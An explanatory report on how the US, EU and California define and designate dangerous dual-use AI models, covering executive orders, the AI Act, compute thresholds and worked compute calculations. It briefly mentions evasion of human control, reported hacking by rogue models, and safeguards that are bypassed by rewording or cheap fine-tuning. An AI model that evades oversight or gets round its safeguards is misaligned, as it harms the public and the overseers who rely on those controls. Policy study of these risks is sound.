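# How governments designate dual-use AI models as a risk to public safety

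## What a designation is and why governments use one

In AI policy, a designation is an official decision or a legal presumption that a particular AI model belongs to a category of dangerous models. Governments mainly worry that a model could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, could carry out a major cyberattack or make one much easier, or could escape human control. The United States defined one such category in an executive order of October 2023 and another in an order of June 2026. The European Union defines its own in the AI Act, and some US states have passed laws that use similar definitions.

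Most of these arrangements are new, and few have faced a hard case. The American process of 2026 also depends on a classified threshold, and the White House had not published the framework around it as of 13 October 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed that day what outsiders could not tell about the framework, starting with which models it covers.

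### Models, weights and release

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on large and varied data so that people can use it for many tasks. Anthropic's Claude models are foundation models, and Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, use the word "frontier" only for the most advanced models of this kind. Training produces, in effect, a very long list of numbers called weights. The model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations with the weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model.

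The *Glossary* from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) lists several kinds of weights: those from the initial training, snapshots from partway through it, and those of fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a narrower purpose. A single model name can therefore cover several sets of weights with different abilities, and an official who designates "the model" has to decide which of them the designation covers.

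Developers release models in two main ways. Many keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. The company can then filter requests, check who is asking, close accounts and withdraw the model. It can also limit access at first. Anthropic first released its Mythos model to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 and announced in June that it would extend access to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

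Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They cannot recall these open-weight models, and NTIA notes that users can remove superficial safeguards and run the models with more permissions than the developer intended. A government that learns of a dangerous ability only after an open release can do very little about it, which is a large part of why officials want to examine models before release.

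### Why one skill serves defence and attack

Export-control officials have long used "dual use" for goods with both civil and military applications. An AI model's civil and military uses can be more closely related than those of a machine tool or a chemical, because both can depend on the same skill. The simplest example is finding flaws in software.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never permitted, such as reading other customers' files. Someone who wants to fix it has to read the code, spot the mistake and trigger it to confirm that it is real. Someone who wants to exploit it does much the same, but then writes a program that breaks in, while the defender writes a patch. If a developer trains a model to refuse all such work, defenders therefore cannot use it to find and confirm vulnerabilities either. A patch protects only the machines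 that have it installed, so releasing a model gradually, to trusted organisations first, can give them a head start on patching.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), addresses both the harmful and the protective uses of AI cyber capabilities. It directs officials to set a threshold of cyber capability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It also directs them to form a clearinghouse that finds vulnerabilities and coordinates patches, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

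In a more recent example, three US agencies said on 2 December 2026 that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies did not name the affected systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they expect cybercriminals and US adversaries to gain such capabilities, and they urged faster upgrades. Such a discovery could help a bank decide which cipher to replace, but it could also help a thief decide where to break in.

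### What a designation picks out

Officials use a designation to separate AI models with dangerous abilities from the rest, and the designation applies to the model itself. The term "foundation model" does not make this distinction, because not all foundation models have such abilities. NTIA makes this point, although it confusingly treats "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms elsewhere in the same text. "Frontier" does not make the distinction either, because it only compares a model with the best of its day.

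Much other regulation applies to something other than the model itself. For example, the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, summarised in National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, apply to certain uses, such as credit scoring, and certain products, such as medical devices with AI as a safety component, regardless of which model is inside.

Governments also designate companies. In February 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Harris and Cho trace the move to a dispute over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The label applied to the company and was not based on a test of any model's capabilities. By contrast, the export controls that the Commerce Department reportedly imposed that June applied to two named Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable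 5. Commerce also keeps an Entity List of foreign firms and other parties that face export restrictions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list on 23 November.

The argument for designating particular models is that governments can identify developers more easily than people who plan to misuse a model. A rule about uses works when people use a system openly, as a hospital does when it buys a diagnostic tool, but someone planning to attack a power grid with a chatbot won't tell the government. The developer is usually a known company, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A rule that covered everything those companies make would include harmless products and miss a newcomer with one dangerous model. Designation also lets officials concentrate scarce testing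 staff on the models that warrant testing.

Critics worry about the power this gives officials. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the June export controls made participation under Executive Order 14409 voluntary in name only, because other developers could see what had happened to Anthropic. The Center is an advocacy group that opposes the administration, and the order expressly rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. But when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 two weeks after the controls, it said it was limiting access at the government's request. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts security review before release as reasonable in principle but objects to review without published thresholds or time limits, because developers then cannot tell whether officials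 are applying a rule or their own preference.

### The steps from definition to withdrawal

Designation schemes differ, but most follow some part of the same sequence of steps. The sequence starts with a legal definition of the abilities that put a model in the category. Officials cannot test every model against that definition, so some schemes add a screen based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A developer can estimate this number before training ends and without testing the model. De Mooy points to a precedent in export control, where governments published bit lengths for encryption and performance figures for hardware so that companies could work out their own obligations while the assessment methods stayed classified.

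The next step is capability evaluations, which test what a model can do with its safeguards on or off. Testers may measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. Even after a high score, someone has to judge whether the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds to what existing technology already makes possible, is significant. Two officials with the same test results could disagree about this.

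If a model is judged to be a risk to public safety, an official designates it and notifies the developer. Depending on the law, the developer may then have to run further tests, report incidents or protect the weights from theft. Executive Order 14409 instead invites the developer to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

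The last step is review or withdrawal, because the facts behind a designation can change. Once many models share an ability and defenders have adapted, a model that used to stand out may add little risk. A risk can also turn out to be greater than estimated. In a 2024 footnote, NTIA called the escape of AI systems from human control an "as-yet speculative" risk and judged that AI agents could not carry out complex tasks independently. By August 2026, the Center for American Progress was referring to numerous recent hacking incidents by rogue models.

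Few designation schemes include every part of the process. Executive Order 14409 provides for tests, a threshold and a decision, but its text contains no compute screen or procedure for ending a designation. The unpublished framework may include either.

### Three legal forms

A designation can be a decision about one named model. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) interprets Executive Order 14409 as giving the Director of the National Security Agency the final decision on whether a model crosses the classified threshold. Until the Director decides that it does, the model has no special status, however capable it is. An official who decides case by case can weigh evidence that a formula would miss. But this process is slow, and when the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the official treats similar models alike.

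Legislators can instead write a presumption that the developer may rebut, which is largely how the EU AI Act works. Once a general-purpose model's training compute passes a set threshold, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer, who knows the model best, has to argue otherwise. Officials can therefore classify very large models quickly and study closely only the disputed ones. But compute is a proxy for capability, and a smaller model with dangerous capabilities will not trigger the presumption, so officials need another way to designate it.

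The remaining form is a definition that applies automatically. In the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), President Biden defined a dual-use foundation model by its training, size, breadth and ability to perform seriously dangerous tasks. Any model that fitted the definition was covered without an official having to name it. Such a definition covers new models from the day they exist, but it leaves developers to classify their own work, and two careful developers could classify similar models differently. A developer who doubts that the definition fits has no decision to appeal, so it has to rely on its own reading or ask the government for one. The status ends if the model no longer fits the definition or the government repeals it, as President Trump did when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

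### The bodies involved

Five public bodies recur in these procedures:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests commercial models and is, in the words of the Department of Commerce, industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency within the US Department of Defense, and its director decides which models are covered frontier models.
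- The Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls for the US Commerce Department.
- The AI Office of the European Commission oversees developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models and publishes research on their risks.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has changed its name more than once. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change described in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Its NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new wording matches an order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

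### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, with its definition of a dual-use foundation model.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act entered into force.
- January 2025: President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI.
- August 2025: The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply.
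- April 2026: Anthropic announced Mythos and released it to selected organisations.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it lifted on 30 June.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.
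- 2 August 2026: The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.
- August 2026: The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models and did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month.
- 24 August 2026: The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, by the account of Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*; Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.
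- 29 September 2026: President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out.
- 4 October 2026: President Trump announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force".
- November 2026: Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier AI still before Congress.
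- 3 December 2026: Administration officials and the accord's signatories set dates for the first controls, most of them at the end of December or January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

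## The legal definition of a dual-use foundation model and its successors

The definition of a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110 had legal force for less than fifteen months, from October 2023 to January 2025. Think tanks and researchers disputed much of its wording, and the definitions that came later kept some of its parts and dropped others. In the text that the Federal Register (2023) printed, a model had to meet all of these conditions:

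- It "is trained on broad data".
- It "generally uses self-supervision".
- It has at least "tens of billions of parameters".
- It "is applicable across a wide range of contexts".
- It "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at certain tasks.
- Those tasks "pose a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

A developer could mostly check a model's data, training method and size from its own records, but someone had to test the model and then judge its performance and risk.

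### How the model is built

The order did not say how broad "broad data" had to be. A chatbot trained on much of the public internet clearly qualifies, but a model trained only on biological data is a harder case. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) uses the example of ESM3, a family of protein models released that June. The Center counted ESM3's training data, which came from 2.78 billion proteins, as broad. It also counted ESM3 as widely applicable because the developers advertised uses in medicine, biology research and clean energy.

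Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, took a narrower view in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They described models that learn only from biological sequences as "narrowly applicable" and suggested a rule that would exclude models limited to images from the definition. The order did not settle whether a model must work across fields or whether breadth within one field is enough. The stricter reading would limit the definition mostly to chatbots and similar systems, while the looser one would include many large scientific models.

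In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its training data, so nobody has to label the data by hand. A chatbot learns to predict the next word, and ESM3 learned to fill in masked parts of proteins. The word "generally" in the definition left room for other kinds of training afterwards. Most large models use self-supervision, so this condition rarely determines whether a model meets the definition.

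The requirement of "at least tens of billions" of parameters, or weights, is loosely drafted, because the minimum could be 10 billion or 20 billion. The largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and meets either threshold, while the versions with 7 billion and 1.8 billion are too small under both. Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the conditions on size and self-supervision, or about 120 excluding narrow models. The size requirement therefore excluded small models but did little to separate dangerous large models from harmless ones.

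Section 3(k) contained no figure for training compute. The order used compute in a separate section, to decide which models its reporting duties covered.

### What the model can do

A model "exhibits" an ability if testers can observe it now. A model "could be easily modified to exhibit" an ability if it lacks that ability but someone could add it with little work, usually by fine-tuning the model on more data. The order set no limit on the money, time, data or skill that an easy modification could require. A change that takes a hobbyist an afternoon is surely easy, but one that takes a specialist laboratory a month and requires private data may not be.

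Before training the open-weight version of ESM3, its developers removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied that others could fine-tune the model on viral data from elsewhere, although it knew of nobody who had done so. It also treated the removal as a sign that the developers had seen a risk of misuse. The removal is weak evidence about the model's ability, since a careful developer might take the same precaution with a harmless model. The Center acknowledged that no public study had measured whether such models add to misuse risk.

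Testing a biology model for this purpose is difficult because an expert cannot always tell whether a new protein sequence is harmful by looking at it, whereas a reader can usually judge whether a chatbot's instructions make sense. The Center pointed out that confirming the danger could require dangerous laboratory experiments, and it proposed testing the same skill on harmless substitutes.

Section 3(k) attached the "serious risk" to the task, so a model that performed very well at a dangerous task could fit the definition even if most attackers lacked the equipment to use its help. NIST interpreted the section in its draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2024). The draft refers to tasks that "can pose" a serious risk, which is slightly wider than the order's "pose". It also warns that a model's measured ability may be a poor guide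 to real harm, because an attack may also need physical infrastructure or a way to distribute a weapon.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control

The order introduced its three examples of a serious risk with "such as by", so other risks could also qualify. NIST's draft also covered sexual abuse images of children and intimate images made without consent, neither of which is on the order's list.

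The weapons example covered a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Help with any one of these was enough. Applying the test requires knowing what non-experts could already do without the model. The test also fits chatbots better than scientific tools, because a chatbot may pass on to a beginner what experts already know, whereas a biological design tool might produce something that no expert knew. The developer of a tool that helped only trained biologists could have argued that the example did not apply, leaving officials to rely on the definition's general wording about serious risk.

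The cyber example was narrow in a different way, since it required powerful attacks through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many possible targets. A model would not match if it found software flaws but could not use them to break in, or if it only wrote convincing scam emails.

The remaining example, "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation, does not specify who does the evading. NTIA took it to mean AI systems that escape their operators' control, while NIST's first draft listed deception and obfuscation among the ways people might misuse a model. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argued that the words could apply to all sorts of software, including encryption. NTIA's reading fits the text best, because the drafters had little reason to write "human" control if they meant a human evader.

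### Safeguards and open weights

Under the last sentence of Section 3(k), a model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with technical safeguards that "attempt to prevent" users from reaching its unsafe capabilities. Officials therefore had to assess what the underlying model could do, regardless of how good its filters were.

The order did not give a reason, but there are several good ones. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of AI 800-1, calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle". A model that refuses a harmful request will often comply if the user rewords it or adds extra text. CDT and Data & Society, two nonprofits that work on technology and civil rights, warned that other companies building products on a model may bypass its original protections, deliberately or by accident. Someone who steals the weights can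 also run the model without the filters on the developer's servers.

Removing dangerous material from the training data was one safeguard that could still affect whether a model met the definition. It may stop the model from gaining a dangerous ability, whereas a filter only blocks an ability the model already has. A developer who removed the data could argue that its model did not exhibit the dangerous performance, but the argument would succeed only if outsiders could not easily restore the ability.

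Under that sentence, a developer could not publish a dangerous open-weight model with refusal training and then argue that the published version was safe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, wrote in its *FLI Response to NIST* (2024) that removing safeguards from open-weight models through fine-tuning is "relatively trivial".

The definition did not mention how a developer released a model, so an open model and a closed one with the same abilities fell into the same category. If the developer of a closed model checked its customers, that did not affect the model's classification, even though such checks may reduce the risk. Officials could consider how a model was released only after deciding that it met the definition.

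### Three hypothetical models

A model with 5 billion parameters trained on protein sequences would be too small to meet the definition, even if tests suggested that it could help design a dangerous toxin. A version with 50 billion parameters would meet the size condition, and the case would then depend on whether protein data is "broad" and whether uses within biology count as a wide range of contexts. The order's drafters set a lower compute threshold for reporting on models trained mainly on biological sequences, but they did not lower the parameter minimum for those models.

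Suppose a company sells a chatbot with 300 billion parameters and very strong filters. Testers who switch off the filters find that it can coach a beginner through a difficult step in making a weapon, but no tester gets the same help with the filters on. The chatbot easily meets the conditions on data, training, size and breadth. The definition covers it despite the filters, because the sentence on safeguards includes models whose safeguards try to block a dangerous ability. If the testers found no such ability with the filters off, the definition would cover the chatbot only if someone could easily add it.

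The last model comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. The small model can keep much of the large model's skill in a chosen area and run on cheaper hardware. Suppose the large model can break into many kinds of computer system on its own, and a copy with 8 billion parameters does nearly as well. Section 3(k) covered the large model but not the copy, again because of the parameter floor, and had no rule for models derived from a covered one. This is the definition's worst result, because an attacker could do almost the same harm with the copy for less money.

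### The dispute over the parameter floor

In February 2024, in response to an earlier NIST request for information, the Future of Life Institute had proposed changing one "and" in the definition to "or". A model would then qualify if it was large and general or if it performed well at seriously dangerous tasks. The change would bring in both the small biology model and the distilled copy.

The change would also cover every large general model, whether or not anyone had found a dangerous ability in it. The Institute intended this, reasoning that such models often have abilities that nobody notices at first. GovAI estimated that the change would have covered roughly 120 models in 2024. A category that large would have been less useful for directing scarce testing staff to the most dangerous models.

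NIST conceded part of the argument without changing the definition. In the first draft, it described parameter counts as a rough guide with an uncertain relationship to any given risk. In the second, it acknowledged that people can misuse many smaller, specialised models but left those models outside the guidance. Schuett and colleagues had suggested the milder solution of keeping the definition and stating that parts of the guidance may suit some models outside it, such as biological design tools. That works for voluntary advice, since a developer loses little by reading guidance meant for someone else, but it works less well when legal duties depend on the definition.

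### How vague is "serious risk"?

Schuett and colleagues thought that few models, if any, posed a serious risk in 2024. They expected others to disagree and worried that cautious companies would treat harmless models as covered. ICLE, by contrast, argued that the same wording could cover nearly every useful AI system, because almost any tool has harmful uses.

ICLE's argument is weakened by the fact that ICLE considers parts of the definition separately, when a model had to meet all the conditions together. Encryption software may help people avoid oversight, but it is not trained on broad data and does not have billions of parameters. The argument is stronger for large models, because developers had only the phrases "high levels of performance" and "serious risk" to judge whether a model qualified.

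The GovAI researchers argued that NIST should keep some of the definition's vagueness because little is known about which models are dangerous. They suggested listing models that probably fall inside or outside the definition, based on training compute or on scores in tests of dangerous abilities. Developers would get an answer in clear cases, and officials could revise the lists as the evidence improved. This seems better than a single precise formula, which would have gone out of date quickly.

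"Easily modified" is also vague. The order could have made it more precise by specifying a budget or level of skill, though either would have needed regular revision as fine-tuning became cheaper. Without such a threshold, developers of open-weight models had to guess what strangers might do with them, and officials could always assume that someone more determined would try.

Another complaint was that NIST's first draft ignored marginal risk (the risk a model adds beyond that of other technology) and the benefits of open models. Jung (2024) argued this in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, written for TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank. He also objected that the draft gave open and closed developers the same advice, although an open developer cannot withdraw a model or limit who uses it.

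Jung overstated part of his case when he wrote that the draft mentions weighing benefits only in a footnote. The draft also tells developers to weigh potential benefits against misuse risks when they set their limits, and to compare the help a model gives an attacker with the attacker's other tools. His point about open developers was stronger, and NIST acted on it. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reported feedback from more than 70 experts and listed changes that included a clearer focus on marginal risk and advice better suited to open models. These changes affected how developers should manage a covered model but left the definition's scope unchanged.

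CDT and Data & Society thought the guidance named too few harms. They wanted it to cover the deliberate use of models to discriminate or spread falsehoods, and said that leaving this out would be "a significant failure". NIST kept its narrower scope but explained the limits more clearly. CDT (2025), commenting alone on the second draft, welcomed the explanation and accepted that the document could not address every important risk. This outcome is reasonable because a definition meant to identify a few unusually dangerous models becomes less useful with each common harm added to it.

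### Revocation and what survives

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The definition in section 3(k) lost its legal force with the rest of the order.

The definition remained in technical guidance after the revocation. NIST had released the second draft of AI 800-1, which quotes the definition, five days before the revocation. On 4 February the agency updated its announcement of the draft and was still inviting comments until 15 March. NIST's online glossary entry for *dual-use foundation model* still gave the definition word for word in May 2026, including the sentence on safeguards. The entry cites Special Publication 800-218A, a NIST guide to secure software development for AI. NTIA's glossary for its 2024 report on open-weight models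 also reproduces the definition.

None of these documents makes a model legally "dual-use" today. Companies may still adopt the definition in their own policies, and officials may use it as a reference, but a developer has no federal duty simply because its model fits the glossary entry.

### The definitions that followed

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), replaced most of the old definition's structure with a single test of cyber ability. Under Section 3, the NSA's director decides whether a model meets the classified cyber threshold. The section sets no conditions on size, training data or breadth. It also omits loss of human control and help with biological weapons, both prominent in the 2023 definition.

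California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) instead defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The act covers dangerous outcomes under a separate term, "catastrophic risk", so a model can be a frontier model without anyone showing that it is dangerous.

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65) and "high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(64). *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) explains that systemic risk depends on these capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the model.

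| Term | What it measures | Harms it names | Do safeguards count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use foundation model (US order of 2023, revoked) | Training data and method, size, breadth, and performance at dangerous tasks | Weapons help for non-experts, automated cyberattacks and evasion of human control, as examples | No. The definition covered models with safeguards. |
| Covered frontier model (US order of 2026) | Advanced cyber capability, against a classified threshold | Cyber only | The order does not say, and the test is classified. |
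| Frontier model (California, SB 53) | Training compute of a foundation model | None in this definition. "Catastrophic risk" separately covers weapons, cyberattacks, other serious crimes and loss of control. | No. Compute decides. |
| Systemic risk (EU AI Act, Article 3(65)) | Risk specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, with wide reach or effects | Harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | The definition does not mention them. |

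These rules classify the three hypothetical models differently. The small biology model cannot become a covered frontier model because the NSA tests only cyber ability, and its training would probably use too little compute for it to count as a frontier model in California. The filtered chatbot is a frontier model in California if its training used enough compute, even if it has no dangerous abilities. The distilled model could be a covered frontier model, since Executive Order 14409 has no parameter floor. It could easily fall below California's compute threshold, and its status in the EU would depend on how close it came to the most advanced models.

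Hacker and colleagues object to linking systemic risk with the most advanced models. They argue that many kinds of model, including older and smaller ones, can cause large-scale manipulation and discrimination. They also note that researchers in finance, where the term "systemic risk" comes from, study how failures spread between institutions as well as the properties of individual banks. On that view, a less capable model used in thousands of important services might pose more systemic risk than a more capable one with few users.

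The EU's AI Act covers discrimination in areas such as credit scoring through its rules for high-risk systems. Those rules do not solve a problem with the benchmark in Article 3(64), which rises as the most advanced models improve. A model can therefore fall below the benchmark while remaining just as dangerous.

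## Training compute as the first screen

A developer has to reserve chips in advance, so it can estimate training compute early from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask developers to make this estimate before the main training run starts.

Training compute is also a rough guide to capability. Models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks, which are standardised tests, so *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, treats compute as a useful proxy. In a separate survey of large models, Epoch AI tested this link by using benchmark scores alone to estimate the compute of models for which it already had figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on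 average. That is accurate enough to tell a model trained with 10²³ operations from one trained with 10²⁶, but not to tell which side of a threshold a model is on when it is close to it.

Very large training runs are also hard to hide. At the speed and efficiency that the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 chips would need about 23 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and about 234 days to perform 10²⁶. A company can't buy, house and power that much hardware without suppliers, utilities and staff knowing. It can much more easily keep the exact number of operations secret. Many developers don't publish this number, and regulators mostly depend on what developers tell them.

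### The formula and a worked example

For a typical language model, a developer can estimate the total from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula C ≈ 6ND estimates training compute, where C is the compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model does about 2 operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more per parameter, for a total of about 6.

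Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American figure of 10²⁶. To reach 10²⁶, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used a similar amount of compute to the first example, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to train Llama 3.1-405B.

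Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can have a higher training compute than a larger one. The Commission's annex includes a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another model in the annex has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A compute threshold of 10²³ FLOP covers only the smaller model. The parameter minimum in the 2023 order would have excluded both.

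A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieves. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ when the true total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold. This margin doesn't matter for most models, but it could for a developer that plans a run to finish just below the threshold.

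The thresholds in the table below all count total operations. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds in operations per second, but FLOP per second measures a computer's speed.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute thresholds between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations and attached different consequences to them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) includes the definition from California's SB 1047, which combined a compute threshold with a minimum training cost. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Researchers who want international agreements on AI have proposed a wider range of thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of their proposals, four of which give figures.

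| Training compute | Rule | Status | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government |
| 10²⁶, for other models | US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | The same reports |
| 10²³, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | European Commission guidelines | In use, not binding | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose, which brings documentation and copyright duties |
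| One third of the original model's compute | European Commission guidelines | In use, not binding | Whoever modifies the model normally takes on a provider's duties |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | In force | A presumption of high-impact capabilities, with duties to notify the Commission and manage systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ | California, SB 53 | In force | The model becomes a "frontier model", and its developer has transparency duties |
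| 10²⁶ | New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act | Enacted | Safety duties, if further conditions are met |
| 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million | California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety duties |
| 10²² or 10²⁵ | Proposals for international agreements | Proposed by researchers | Licensing or monitoring |
| 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ | Proposals for international agreements | Proposed by researchers | A ban on the training run |

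The 2023 order set the compute threshold for biology models at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10²⁶. Models of proteins and DNA are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed almost all of them. A protein model with 5 billion parameters passes 10²³ operations after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens.

The EU also uses 10²³ FLOP, but as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. A model can exceed the figure and still not qualify. The Commission's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech. The Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP, but raised the figure after deciding that several of the small models it had based the proposal on were academic or non-profit research projects that the Act should not cover.

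### Which operations count

Under the Commission's general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes initial training, later fine-tuning and the generation of training data. The rule excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

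If a developer trains on private synthetic data, meaning data that a model has written, it must count the operations used to generate that data. This includes discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 has to count the operations for all 100. The developer need not count the operations used to generate public synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer can therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

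The formula is harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it counts only the active parameters, which is below the EU threshold, and 9 × 10²⁵ if it counts all of them, which is far above. Counting only the active parameters is correct because the idle ones perform no operations. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but it is meant only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The Commission's annex has no separate rule for mixtures of experts, so their developers have to count actual operations or estimate compute from the hardware used.

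When the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the extra compute counts toward that model's total. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the rule differs for other companies. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or another 5 trillion tokens of training. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is lower than the limit that would apply in this example if the company knew the original figure.

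The Commission admits that few modifications may meet the one-third threshold today, but even a cheap modification can be dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 of compute. The one-third rule does very little about people who remove safeguards this way, because it is designed to identify companies that have more or less built a new model.

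California's SB 53 also adds together the compute used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. It gives much less detail than the Commission's annex on matters such as synthetic data.

### How many models cross each threshold

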